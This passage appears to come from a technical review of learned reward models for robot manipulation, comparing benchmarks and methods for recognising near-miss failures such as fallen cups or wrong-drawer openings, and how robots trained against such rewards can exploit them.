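RoboArena has no moment-by-moment rewards, so Tian and colleagues had to produce them. They had GVL score a pair of attempts ten times and kept a set of scores that ranked the pair as the human evaluator had. They then used the scores for the worse attempt as an example in the prompt. In one test video, in which a robot drops a wiper, GVL's reward fell sharply at the drop only when the prompt included such an example.

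This is encouraging evidence that real failures gave GPT-5 information that its general training had not. However, the examples came from the same tasks the researchers tested, so the gains may be smaller on tasks for which nobody has collected failures. None of the three prompts added successful videos in place of the failures, a comparison that would have shown how much of the improvement came from seeing the robot and the scene. Prompting also leaves the network unchanged, so the experiment provides little evidence about how many failures a reward model would need in training.

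### Motion without effect and wrong destinations

Liang and colleagues built RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark that separates different kinds of failure, which RoboArena's scores do not. It contains 1,117 videos of robots attempting 52 tasks under learned policies, and the failures arose naturally. Two of its four groups of videos resemble the near-misses in the cup example. One covers motion without effect, such as wiping a table with an empty gripper or pressing a switch that does not flip. The other covers broken constraints, such as putting a product in the wrong basket.

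The researchers tested 27 evaluators. Most were specialised reward models, and the rest were mainly general-purpose vision-language models. Because the evaluators used different scales, the researchers set each one's threshold for a success-level score on each task at the median final score it gave to completed attempts. The table shows how often the 34 failed attempts in the two groups reached that threshold.

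| Evaluator | Main training | Failures with a success-level score |
|---|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | Labels from people, recorded successes and other models | 3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | General-purpose | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | General-purpose | 9% |
| Robometer | Robot video, including failed attempts | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General-purpose | 12% |
| VLAC-Cut | Robot video, including failures and recoveries | 50% |
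| TOPReward | A general-purpose model with no reward training | 56% |
| Large Reward Models (progress version) | Robot, human and simulated demonstrations | 56% |
| VLAC-8B | Robot and human video | 72% |

By definition, about half of the completed attempts score below their own median, so an evaluator that assigned scores at random would also give about half of the failures a success-level score. The evaluators at 50% or 56% therefore did about as well as chance, and VLAC-8B did worse, apparently scoring some failures higher than real successes. With only 34 attempts, one video accounts for 3%, so small differences within either half of the table mean little.

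The two models in the table that learned partly from human video are both near the bottom. This fits the suspicion that such video teaches a model to accept near-misses, but does not establish it. TOPReward, which had no reward training, did as badly as Large Reward Models, and VLAC-Cut was at chance although its training included failures. The models also differ in size, in the labels they learned from and in how they produce a score. The progress score from Large Reward Models rarely changes, which could explain its result regardless of the videos it learned from.

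Although GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are general-purpose models, they ranked near the top, giving few of these failures a success-level score. VIP and LIV started from much weaker networks.

### When the score should fall

A final judgement of success or failure is enough to sort finished attempts, but a robot that receives reward at every step also needs the score to drop when something goes wrong. Liang and colleagues labelled each video moment by moment, giving some credit while a robot carried an object and withdrawing that credit if the robot released the object in the wrong place.

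The general-purpose models flagged drops and failed releases much more often than they predicted setbacks in general, but they hardly responded to wrong destinations. They caught between 4% and 35% of wrong destinations when shown two neighbouring images and asked whether the robot was now closer to finishing, and at most 6% when scoring the whole video at once. Several specialised evaluators did better, though none caught more than half. Liang and colleagues suggest that a drop looks like a setback, whereas a placement in the wrong basket looks like progress unless the model checks it against the instruction.

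Another group in the benchmark covers attempts in which the robot achieves something and then loses it, such as when a cup stands on the shelf for a moment and then topples. The losses in this group come from only seven attempts. Robometer registered 55% of them and one version of Robo-Dopamine 68%, while RoboReward registered none. In one video, a robot putting books back knocks over the whole shelf. Liang and colleagues plotted nine evaluators' scores for this video. Five fell almost to zero, but two ended higher than they had been before the shelf fell.

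For 17 of the 27 evaluators, scores on attempts that went backwards or ended unfinished usually followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task.

Some errors occur because the camera view hides part of the task. The benchmark labels each view according to whether it shows enough to judge the task, and nearly every evaluator was less accurate when the decisive part was hidden. In 22 videos where the camera showed nothing of the task, six of the seven general-purpose models still reported progress at most of the steps when comparing neighbouring images. The prompt forced them to choose between better and worse, which partly explains this result. But a robot's reward in training is usually a number with no option for "cannot tell", so a fallen cup hidden behind the gripper would cause the same difficulty.

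### Failures from fourteen sources

RRM-Bench-1K draws on a single robot platform. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) contains 2,197 attempts from fourteen public sources, with several types of robot arm and both household and assembly tasks. Slightly more than half of the attempts failed. Three quarters of the failures were accidental, and the rest came from deliberate mistakes or recordings altered afterwards. Thirteen models judged from the recordings whether each attempt had succeeded.

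Gemini 3 Flash, the best of these models, averaged 77% balanced accuracy across the sources. If it misclassified successes and failures at the same rate, and a robot succeeded on one attempt in ten, only about 27% of the attempts it accepted would be real successes.

Scores varied widely between sources. Gemini 3 Flash scored 90% on one collection of staged mistakes. On a collection of precise assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a part is fully seated, it scored 60%, and no other model did better. Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that the models do well when a failure leaves an object visibly in the wrong place and perform close to chance when it depends on physical contact. If so, a cup lying on its side should be one of the easier near-misses to judge, at least with a clear view, and a cup balanced on the edge of the shelf should be much harder.

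The attempts are difficult to judge partly because the important detail takes up so little of the image. In another experiment, Gemini 3 Flash first chose the region most relevant to the judgment, then judged a cropped version of the video. Its average score rose by just over two points. Cropping corrected 223 judgments but made 160 correct ones wrong. On the assembly tasks, the model still scored only 59% with cropping.

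Five of the models were specially trained to detect robot failures. All five did worse than the general-purpose models they were built from, and the only general-purpose model in the test that any of them beat was the smallest. The special training may not have carried over well to recordings from other sources. One of the five, Guardian, scored 85% on a set of altered recordings from its own developers, the best of any model. It averaged about 60% on the eleven other sources with both successes and failures, excluding a second set from the same developers.

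Guardian's training data included plenty of failures, so a lack of them cannot explain this result. Navasardyan and colleagues warn that a model can learn to recognise how someone constructed a set of failures instead of learning what failure looks like. Success-only data creates a different problem, but a similar caution applies to fixing it, because a high score on failures from the same source as the training data is weak evidence of how well a model will recognise new ones.

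The models also tended to answer "success" when the evidence was ambiguous, though the close reading of the reasoning behind such errors covered only Gemma 4. Some of the specialised models instead answered "failure" for almost every attempt, while RoboReward accepted all 30 attempts from one source that contains only failures.

FailBench does not settle how well the newest models judge success. It includes GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash but not GPT-6.1 Sol, which did well on RRM-Bench-1K. Some of its labels may also be wrong, because the researchers took them from the original sources and inspected only about a quarter of the videos.

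### What happens when a robot trains against the reward

In all of these tests, the failures came from someone else's robot, whereas a robot in training produces its own. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for judging robots, describes as "largely undeveloped" the research on how far a robot can train against a learned judge before the score stops reflecting how well it does the task. Luo and colleagues provide one of the few careful measurements of this limit.

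In the drawer experiment, training with Robometer as the reward model increased both successes and wrong-drawer failures. A control experiment shows that Robometer's reward was responsible for the added failures. The control used the same starting policy and training method, but its reward was the simulator's exact measurement of how far the correct drawer had opened. Success rose by 13.9 percentage points, and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. Training with RoboReward gave much the same result as training with Robometer.

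Luo and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a real robot arm, with 120 attempts for each condition.

| Policy | Opened the correct drawer | Opened the wrong drawer and failed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the exact measurement | 20.0% | 10.0% |

An ordinary accuracy test would have given little warning. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but higher than a randomly chosen wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. The overall figure was higher mainly because most of the robot's early failures achieved nothing and were easy to reject. Any benchmark that averages over all failures, including FailBench, could hide a similar weakness.

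Robometer gave the wrong-drawer failures high scores because it detected that a drawer had opened without properly checking which one. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one.

A second task revealed a clearer shortcut. The robot had to stack a red cube on a wooden block, with a similarly coloured cube nearby as a decoy. Robometer gave higher scores when the stacked cube had started in one particular position, whether it was the red cube or the decoy. Training raised the share of wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% when the decoy started in that position, and eliminated them when the two cubes swapped places.

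To confirm the cause, Luo and colleagues altered the images before Robometer scored them. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object the instruction had not named to its original place and rendered the scene again. Stacking the wrong cube then earned no reward. With this reward, training eliminated wrong-cube stacks even in the arrangement that had produced so many, and success rose from 19% to 82%. The method needs a simulator that can reset objects. It also would not help with a fallen cup, because the instruction names the cup.

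They also propose a check to run before training. An engineer records the untrained robot, labels its attempts, and compares the average reward for a worrying type of failure with the average for the attempts it could replace. In nine experiments, this comparison correctly predicted whether training would make the failure more common. For the cup, the engineer would watch a few hundred attempts and check whether fallen cups score higher than the average attempt.

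### A reward trained on kitchen video

Robometer and RoboReward were trained partly on failures. Luo and colleagues also tested LIV, a reward trained on success-only human video clips from EPIC-KITCHENS. They computed the reward by comparing the last frame of the robot's attempt with the instruction.

The task was again to stack the red cube, this time with a blue cube as the decoy. The robot's policy generates movements from random noise. Training changed only how often the policy started from each of 24 fixed noise patterns, not the policy itself. Luo and colleagues ran the training four times and tested each result on 64 attempts. The table gives totals across the four runs.

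| Training | Stacked the red cube | Stacked the blue cube instead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 of 256 | 72 of 256 |
| With LIV's reward | 16 of 256 | 177 of 256 |
| With the simulator's measurement | 226 of 256 | 17 of 256 |

LIV's reward, trained on successful human clips, made the robot much worse at the task and much better at a near-miss, because in this scene it scored the wrong outcome higher than the right one. In all four runs, the average LIV score was lower than the untrained policy's for the policy that nearly always stacked the correct cube, and higher for the policy that mostly stacked the wrong cube.

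Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the concern about success-only human video, and it supports that concern. The negatives in LIV's training will rarely show the same action done to the wrong object in the same scene. Luo and colleagues recommend adding such negatives to reward models' training data.

But the experiment does not show that its absence caused the error. The simulated cubes look nothing like the kitchens in LIV's training videos, and human video alone had not been enough for LIV in a simulated kitchen either. The average scores differed by only about 0.01, so a small bias toward one part of the image could have decided the outcome, as a cube's position did with Robometer. Luo and colleagues did not test a version of LIV trained with failures, or CLIP, the network that LIV started from. The four runs also come from one of two sets that the researchers examined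 closely because wrong-object failures had increased in every run. Those failures increased in 11 of all 20 runs of this kind, which included other tasks and rewards.

The result also provides little evidence about the effect of where clips end. A stack counted only if the cube, whatever its colour, rested on the block and the gripper no longer touched it. The released gripper therefore appeared in both the successes and the near-misses, so it could not have caused LIV to prefer the blue cube. None of the experiments trained a reward model on the same clips cut at different moments, or used one to score Something-Something's pretended actions.

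## Corrections that use only successful video

A reward model must learn to tell a fallen cup from a standing one, but recording failures takes extra work for every task. Researchers have therefore tried to teach the difference using only successful recordings. *ReWiND* and the RoboReward project of Lee and colleagues use constructed negatives, examples of failure made by editing a success. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses no negatives and instead changes what the model predicts. All three methods rely heavily on robot recordings, but engineers could make the same edits to Ego4D clips.

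### Playing a success backwards

ReWiND's reward model takes an instruction and the frames so far, and predicts what fraction of the task is complete. In an ordinary demonstration of $T$ frames, the target at frame $t$ is $t/T$. If the training program pairs the video with an instruction for a different task, the target is 0 at every frame.

To construct a failure, the program stops the video at a random frame $i$, discards the rest, and plays some of the preceding frames backwards. After $t$ reversed frames, the target is

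$$\frac{i-t}{T}$$

Suppose the cup clip has 60 frames, and the program stops at frame 45 and plays the previous 15 frames backwards. The target rises to 0.75, then falls to 0.5 as the cup moves away from the shelf. *ReWiND* gives the example of reversing a video just after a robot grasps a cup, which makes the robot appear to let go of it.

The program edits 80% of the training videos this way. In a tenth of those, it reverses only the last three frames, to imitate an attempt that almost succeeds. Each video has 16 frames by this stage, so three frames cover almost a fifth of the demonstration.

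The reversed frames keep their old targets. Frame 30 of the cup clip has a target of 0.5 whether it appears in the forward or the reversed part of the video, so a network that scored each image separately would learn almost nothing from rewinding. A network that uses the whole sequence learns that its score should not simply grow with the number of frames. Rewinding therefore mainly discourages the network from using elapsed time as a shortcut.

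ReWiND also guards against the same shortcut by giving the network the position of only the first frame. Giving it the position of every frame raised the rank correlation between its scores and the frame order in unfamiliar successful videos from 0.79 to 0.85, but made it worse at ranking failed attempts.

They measured that ranking on 17 simulated tasks that were absent from training. For each task, they trained a separate policy and collected two failures, two attempts that came close to the goal without reaching it, and two successes. A rank correlation of 1 means that the model put the three groups in the right order. ReWiND scored 0.82, compared with 0.71 when every position was marked and 0.56 without rewinding. Swapping two neighbouring groups lowers a task's correlation from 1 to 0.5, so an average of 0.82 could result from such a swap in about a third of the tasks.

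LIV, with no training beyond its kitchen videos, scored −0.32 on this test, meaning it tended to rank failures above successes. Further training on 100 demonstrations from the simulator raised its score to 0.47. The unfamiliar look of the scenes could explain much of the low initial score, as in LIV's other simulated tests.

The improvement from 0.56 to 0.82 is good evidence that rewinding helps with unedited failures, since these came from a policy that was still learning. But many of them probably stopped short of completing the task. *ReWiND* illustrates a robot stuck near the button it should press, a scene that, unlike a cup lying on its side, resembles an unfinished demonstration. When Tian and colleagues compared models with human judges, ReWiND was one of three whose agreement with people was close to chance on tool use.

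On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice with ReWiND's reward raised the average success rate over five tasks from 12% to 68%. The tasks included folding a towel and putting a cup on a plate. Practice with the reward from *Video-Language Critic* raised the average only from 8% to 10%.

During this practice, a person watched every attempt, and when the robot succeeded, gave it a bonus and ended the attempt. In simulation, a success bonus alone led to almost no successes, so the learned reward clearly contributed. But that reward guided the robot towards the finish, while the person judged whether it had succeeded. The researchers considered judging success by a threshold on the model's score instead, but rejected this because the range of scores varied too much between new tasks. The robot results therefore do not show whether ReWiND can recognise a fallen cup as a failure.

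### Changing the instruction or cutting the ending

RoboReward's model watches a whole attempt and grades its final state. Lee and colleagues define the grades as follows:

- 1: nothing relevant to the instruction has changed.
- 2: there is a small change towards the goal, but not enough.
- 3: there is good progress, but the attempt misses a major requirement or several smaller ones.
- 4: the result is nearly right and misses one minor requirement.
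- 5: the result meets every requirement.

Lee and colleagues take most of their videos from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of about a million robot demonstrations from many laboratories. Since these are demonstrations, they all receive a grade of 5. Lee and colleagues then use the same videos to create examples with lower grades in two ways.

Counterfactual relabelling keeps the video and changes the instruction. GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, first describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state. For each grade from 1 to 4, it then plans a different way for the video to fall short of a new command. A smaller language model writes one command for each grade, and GPT-5 mini checks that the set is consistent, restarting the process if it is not. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove would earn the lowest grade for the command "clean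 the pot on the stove" and partial credit for a command to put the pepper on a shelf, because the robot did move the pepper.

Clipping keeps the instruction but ends the video at an early, middle or late point. GPT-5 mini checks these examples too, by comparing the proposed grade with sampled frames, including the last one. This matters most for late cuts, because the task may already be complete when the video stops. The check also removes commands that name objects not in the scene.

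The finished collection has 45,072 training examples and 2,831 benchmark examples. One person reviewed each benchmark example and discarded it if the grade did not fit. The reviewer's screen showed GPT-5 mini's reasoning about the grade, which could have made some wrong grades look right.

### Training with and without the constructed negatives

Lee and colleagues trained the smaller of their two models on three mixtures of data. All three included 7,337 examples from RoboArena, the only source of recorded failures. The table shows the average distance between the model's grade and the correct grade, so lower is better. The top row shows the same network before any reward training.

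| Training data | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| RoboArena and successful demonstrations | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, with relabelled instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, with relabelled instructions and clipped videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Adding successful demonstrations without negatives left the model worse on the benchmark as a whole than before training. In that mixture, every video from outside RoboArena had a grade of 5, and RoboArena uses a single robot platform. A model could therefore fit the data by giving a 5 to anything filmed on another robot. This shortcut is the most likely explanation for the decline, although the published errors do not show whether the grades were too high or too low. If the explanation is right, the result is one of the clearest examples of damage from success-only data.

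The constructed negatives repaired that damage but made almost no difference on RoboArena. The overall figure is an equally weighted average over 23 sources, so RoboArena counts for 1/23 of it, although it supplies 1,000 of the 2,831 videos. The other 22 sources started as successful demonstrations, so their low grades come from the same kinds of editing as the low grades in training.

Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's failures lack variety because they come from one platform, and that the constructed negatives supply it. The model may instead have learned to recognise the edits. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the sources outside RoboArena contain no recorded failures to test on. It also lacks a mixture with constructed negatives but no RoboArena data, so it does not test whether edited successes can replace recorded failures.

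The larger RoboReward model did well as a reward for a real robot arm. The only reward was the model's grade at the end of each attempt, and no person confirmed success, so this was a harder test than ReWiND's. The table gives success rates over 20 attempts.

| Reward used in training | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
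| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person's judgment | 75% | 90% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model for robotics, mistakenly gave a score of 5 to an attempt that ended with a monkey still hanging above a towel. Clipped videos directly target this kind of error. But RoboReward's training also included failures from RoboArena, so its success can't be attributed to the constructed negatives alone.

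In the tests by Liang and colleagues, RoboReward was useful for choosing among finished attempts. The 10% of attempts it scored highest included about twice the usual share of full completions. RoboReward was poor at tracking an attempt in progress, partly because its five-grade scale is too coarse to register most changes.

### One clip, edited three ways

To compare the edits, suppose the cup clip has 60 frames. The cup first stands on the shelf at frame 50, and by frame 60 the hand has let go and is out of view.

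| Version of the clip | Last frame | Target or grade |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Cup standing, hand gone | 1 in ReWiND, 5 in RoboReward |
| Cut before release, at frame 50 | Cup standing, hand around it | 4 in RoboReward |
| Last ten frames reversed | Cup standing, hand around it again | 0.83 in ReWiND |
| Instruction changed to "lay cup on its side on shelf" | Cup standing, hand gone | Probably 3 or 4 in RoboReward |
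| Real near-miss, not an edit | Cup on its side, hand gone | Should be low |

The cut clip teaches the model that a task is not quite finished while the cup is still in the gripper, which would help penalize a robot that never lets go. But the cup stands upright in both the cut and original clips, so the edit, like a clip that runs on past completion, rewards the model for checking the gripper instead of the cup. RoboReward's rules treat releasing the gripper as a minor requirement, which limits the effect to one grade.

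Reversing the last ten frames has a similar effect. ReWiND's target falls from 1 to 0.83 as the hand returns, although the cup has not moved. If the program reverses more of the clip, the hand carries the cup back to the counter along the same path. Liang and colleagues object that a real setback, such as a dropped object, unfolds forwards in time. A dropped cup also lands somewhere that no frame of the demonstration shows.

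Only the changed instruction involves the cup's orientation. The same video is a success under one command and a partial failure under another, so the model has to use the command. But the examples still don't include a fallen cup, so the model could fit them by giving a low grade whenever the command contains "on its side", regardless of the cup's orientation. A real video of someone laying a bottle on its side on a shelf would rule out that shortcut, because the same words would appear with a high grade.

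Liang and colleagues make a related point about placing an object in the wrong spot. In a real failure of that kind, the scene is different under the same instruction, whereas relabelling changes only the instruction. A model that carefully checks the instruction against the scene would handle both cases, but the training examples do not require such care.

Each edit can also leave its own traces. A cut video tends to stop in mid-movement, a reversed one may show spilled water climbing back into a jug, and a generated command may be worded differently from a human-written one. Lee and colleagues tried to reduce the difference in wording by asking for commands in the style of the original. A simple further check would be to hide the video and test how well the model can predict the grade from the command alone.

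Cutting and rewinding weaken one link between endings and success, because a clip's last frame no longer always deserves a high score. For "put cup on shelf", however, a motionless scene with no hand in it still appears only as a success, and both edits can make the hand's absence a more important cue. Relabelling gives such a scene a low score under a different command, so stillness alone is no longer enough to predict a high score. But relabelling does not supply the near-miss, in which a still, hand-free scene fails the original command.

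### Scoring each movement

Dream2Reward checks whether the scene is changing as it would in a successful attempt, so it doesn't need edited failures. Zhang and colleagues train it on robot demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment and on EgoDex, a collection of first-person videos of people handling objects. When recordings have success labels, they keep only those marked successful. Otherwise, they treat the demonstrations as successes.

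The model samples the video four times a second. An image network, which stays fixed during training, turns each frame into a grid of numbers. A second network uses the instruction and four frames ending half a second ago to predict what the grid would be now if the task were going well. The expected change, $v$, is this predicted grid minus the grid from half a second ago. The actual change, $u$, is the grid for the current camera image minus that same earlier grid.

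The reward compares the two changes in direction and size:

$$a=\cos(u,v),\qquad m=\exp\!\left(-\left|\log\frac{\lVert u\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}\right|\right),\qquad r=a\,m-0.3\,(1-m)$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the changes point the same way and −1 if they are opposite, and $m$ is 1 if they are equally large. Zhang and colleagues also keep $r$ between −1 and 1. If the scene changes in roughly the right direction, with $a=0.8$, but half as much as expected, then $m=0.5$ and the reward is 0.25. If $a=-0.8$ and $m$ is still 0.5, the reward is −0.55. A robot that freezes when it should be moving gets about −0.3.

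Zhang and colleagues prove that if two movements end in scenes with the same progress score and match the predicted size equally well, their formula gives a higher reward to the one that agrees better with the predicted direction. A reward based only on the progress score would be the same for both. The proof takes the prediction as given, so the method still depends on how well it predicts what should happen next.

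The training data still contain no failures. Instead, the formula distinguishes failure from success by treating departures from the expected movement as mistakes. This is reasonable when a cup tips over, but it also penalises a robot that reaches the right result by an unusual route. Once the cup is on its side, the network has to predict a successful next step from a scene that may not appear in any demonstration, and training does little to determine that prediction.

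Dream2Reward goes furthest in separating the end of a clip from success. It gives the last frame no special label and treats it, like any other frame, as the result of the preceding half-second. Moving a clip boundary by a second would add or remove a few training examples without changing the rest.

The drawback is that the reward cannot directly detect whether the task is done. Suppose a ten-second attempt produces about 40 scores, and the cup takes half a second to topple. The fall affects only about three of those scores. If each drops from 0.6 to −0.4, the average for the attempt falls by just 0.075. The hand then draws back much as it would after a success, and the robot may earn reward for that movement too.

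### Testing Dream2Reward on 400 recordings

Zhang and colleagues tested the reward on 400 recordings of a real robot doing four tasks, such as putting a cucumber on a plate and a package into a bag. Half of the recordings were human demonstrations, all successful. The other 200 came from a trained policy, which succeeded in 34 and failed in 166.

The main measure is the chance that a random failure gets a lower average reward than a random success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Dream2Reward scored 0.95, Robometer 0.93 and Robo-Dopamine 0.41. Dream2Reward's score is impressive because it used no failed attempts in training, while Robometer did.

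But every failure came from the policy, and people supplied 200 of the 234 successes. Imagine a score that could only tell whether a person or the policy had produced a recording. It would rank every failure below the 200 human successes and tie it with the policy's 34. Counting each tie as half, its result would be

$$\frac{200+0.5\times34}{234}\approx0.93$$

That equals Robometer's figure and is almost as high as Dream2Reward's. Dream2Reward learned from demonstrations what to expect, and people and policies may well move a robot differently, for instance in how smoothly it moves or how often it pauses. The test therefore cannot show how much of the 0.95 comes from recognising failure.

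Tests with parts of the model removed give mixed evidence on whether its score reflects only driving style. The model scored 0.92 when it compared only the size of the changes, and the same when it compared only their direction. It could therefore do almost as well without knowing which way things were moving, which a difference in driving style could explain. Removing the instruction lowered the score to 0.80, which suggests that the score also depends on the task, since a style of movement should be visible without the instruction. Ranking the policy's 200 attempts separately would give a clearer answer.

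Another test avoids the problem because it uses RoboArena, where policies made all the attempts. Zhang and colleagues centred each model's rewards on its median for the task. During poorly rated attempts, Dream2Reward's rewards were below the median at 74.5% of steps, compared with 41.3% for Robometer and 6.1% for Robo-Dopamine. Its rewards also depended less on elapsed time than those of the other two models.

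The difference was much smaller near the end of an attempt. Over the last fifth, Dream2Reward scored successes an average of 0.098 higher than failures, on a scale where 1 is a typical deviation from the median, compared with 0.056 for Robometer. Dream2Reward did better than the alternatives, but most of its information came from how the robot moved rather than how the attempt finished.

Dream2Reward also worked as the only reward for training in simulation. A robot trained with it learned to close a drawer and a microwave almost every time, while one trained with Robo-Dopamine's reward succeeded at neither task. A likely near-miss in these tasks is a drawer or door that stops short of closing, and a reward that penalises stalled movement suits that kind of failure.

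On the real robot, Zhang and colleagues used each reward model to label 100 recordings per task, then trained another network on those labels to steer the policy. The table combines the four tasks.

| Reward used to steer the policy | Successes in 200 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 34 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 45 |
| Robometer | 56 |
| Dream2Reward | 69 |

The improvement over the unsteered policy is too large to be luck. The lead over Robometer, 13 attempts out of 200, could be luck, but even a tie would mean that a reward trained only on successes had matched one trained partly on failures. This is the best evidence that successful demonstrations can be enough to train a useful reward.

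Zhang and colleagues did not train a version without EgoDex's human videos, so it is unclear how much those videos contributed. Liang and colleagues did not include Dream2Reward or ReWiND among their 27 evaluators, so there are no comparable figures for how either method scores an object left in the wrong place.

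## Adding recorded and simulated failures

A recording of a failed attempt can show a reward model a fallen cup, which no edit of a successful clip can do. Such recordings also allow something close to a causal test. If a model trained with them rejects near-misses that an otherwise identical model trained without them accepts, the lack of failures was at least part of the problem. Tian and colleagues called for more data of this kind after their tests against human judges. Five projects have trained reward models on such data, and three also trained a version without the failures.

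### Robot failures added to a model of human video

Yang and colleagues built Adapt2Reward to detect failures such as a drawer left partly open. They started with a video-language network trained on 17 million examples of images and videos with text, and then on Something-Something V2. That dataset includes pretended and failed actions, so the network had probably already been trained on some labelled human failures. They trained it further on human videos and on recordings of a simulated robot arm. There were 560 recordings for each robot task, and half showed failures. Some failures came from random movements. Others were near-successes, made by adding noise to successful movements or by recording policies trained with reinforcement learning.

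The method sorts each task's failure videos into three groups by similarity. For closing a drawer, one group showed the arm wandering without touching the drawer, another closing the drawer and then reopening it, and the third lining up with the drawer but never closing it. Each group gets a failure prompt, a short learned code placed before the task description, so the network has one text for "closing drawer" and three for different ways of failing at it.

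Let $v$ be the network's list of numbers for a successful video, $t$ the list for its description, $t_j$ the lists for all descriptions in the training batch, and $f_1,f_2,f_3$ the lists for the task's three failure texts. Training raises the fraction

$$\frac{e^{v\cdot t/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{v\cdot t_j/\tau}+\sum_{k=1}^{3}e^{v\cdot f_k/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant. A successful video therefore has to match its own description better than it matches any of the failure texts. For a failed video, training raises a similar fraction, which is large when the video matches the text for its own kind of failure better than it matches the plain description. If the recordings included a cup lying on the shelf, this objective would push it away from "put cup on shelf".

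Yang and colleagues tested the reward on unfamiliar tasks. They trained it on robot videos of three tasks, such as opening a drawer, then had a planner use it for four others, such as closing a drawer. DVD and LIV were trained on the same successful videos but no failures. The table shows average success rates.

| Training videos | DVD | LIV | Adapt2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot only | 19% | 28% | 30% |
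| Robot and 3 human tasks | 28% | 36% | 45% |
| Robot and 6 human tasks | 32% | 39% | 69% |
| Robot and 9 human tasks | 40% | 39% | 67% |

With robot recordings alone, Adapt2Reward barely beat LIV, even though only Adapt2Reward trained on failures. Its lead became large once the training data also included human videos of other tasks. Perhaps the human videos taught the model to recognise a wider range of tasks, and the robot failures taught it how attempts go wrong. But the three methods use different networks and losses, so the table can't show how much the failures contributed.

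A version of Adapt2Reward trained without failures is a better comparison, and it did worse than the full version in altered scenes and on unfamiliar tasks. Yang and colleagues also tried the obvious way of using failures, a binary loss that labels successes 1 and failures 0. That version generalised less well than the one with failure prompts, and it gave high rewards to failed attempts on an unfamiliar task. Mixing random failures with near-successes worked better than using either kind alone.

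All of this took place in simulation. The original worry about the drawer remains untested, because the simulator used the same lenient threshold for a closed drawer as DVD's experiments did.

### Comparing recordings in pairs

A failed attempt is hard to label frame by frame, because progress can rise, stall and fall. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) avoids such labels. A training program can use the fact that a failed attempt was worse than a successful attempt at the same task without specifying how far the failed attempt got.

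The training collection has 1,059,370 recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people, including 37,030 clips from EPIC-KITCHENS. About 140,000 recordings, or 13%, belong to sources that contain failures, and nearly three quarters of those come from simulators. Successful robot recordings mostly get the usual progress targets, which rise steadily from 0 to 1. The model also takes two videos and estimates the probability $P$ that the first shows the task done better. The loss is $-\log P$ if the first is better and $-\log(1-P)$ otherwise.

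The program builds these pairs by matching a success with a worse attempt at the same task, a video with a rewound version of itself, or a video of the stated task with one of a different task. EPIC-KITCHENS has no labels for failed attempts, so its clips can be used only in the last two kinds of pair. The human videos in Robometer's training are therefore still success-only data with constructed negatives. They still seem to have been useful. In early trials, training on EPIC-KITCHENS alone helped the model score robot videos, whereas training on EgoDex, the other first-person video collection the researchers tried, did not.

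Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained versions with and without the failures and tested each on recordings from new scenes, some made with robots absent from training. In the table, frame order is the correlation between a model's scores and elapsed time in successful videos. Ranking is a rank correlation for failed, partial and successful attempts at the same task, and the gap is the average difference in final score between successes and failures.

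| Training | Frame order | Ranking | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress targets only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and comparisons, no recorded failures | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Progress and comparisons, with recorded failures | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The frame-order column hardly changes, so an engineer who tested only on successful videos would have thought the three versions equally good. Adding recorded failures raised the ranking score from 0.54 to 0.64. If the model never gave two attempts the same score, it would have ordered 82% of pairs correctly instead of 77%. This is direct evidence that the lack of failures in the training data had been hurting the model.

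Constructed negatives seem to have mattered even more. The step from 0.31 to 0.54 came from comparisons that needed no failed attempts. In separate tests on the full model, removing rewound videos lowered the ranking score to 0.48, while removing the pairs that set better attempts against worse ones lowered it only to 0.585. This may be because every recording in the collection can be rewound, while failures make up a small part of it.

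A smaller experiment in a simulator called LIBERO tested how adding failures affects what a robot learns. The researchers trained one reward model on 1,709 successful demonstrations and another on those plus 1,929 failures, which they made by replaying demonstrations with noise in the movements. On unfamiliar tasks, adding the failures raised the ranking score from 0.74 to 0.92 and doubled the gap. The researchers then used both models to train simulated robots from scratch to close a drawer and a microwave. The robots learned faster with the model trained with failures, though the evidence is limited to these two tasks in one simulator.

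On a real arm, an existing policy took a bowl out of a dish rack in 20% of attempts. After about 45 minutes of practice with Robometer's reward, it succeeded in 85%, compared with 55% after practice with RoboReward. Robometer's own output determined when an attempt counted as a success. On a two-stage task with corn, a pot and a lid, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%. These results compare two quite different models, so they are weak evidence about the effect of adding failures. Even with the added failures, Robometer is not safe to optimise against in general, since it gave high scores to robots opening the wrong drawer in experiments by Luo and colleagues.

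### Four ways to obtain a failure

Recording failures on a robot is slow, so an engineer who needs them for a new task has to choose which kind to collect. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) compared four kinds of failures on five tasks: putting a spoon on a plate, putting tape in a box, taking the lid off a pot, pouring from a cup into a box, and stacking cups. They kept the successful robot demonstrations and the training procedure the same and varied the source of the failures.

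- For hand-guided failures, an operator moved the robot's arm through a failed attempt, put the objects back exactly where they had been, and had the robot replay the movement on camera.
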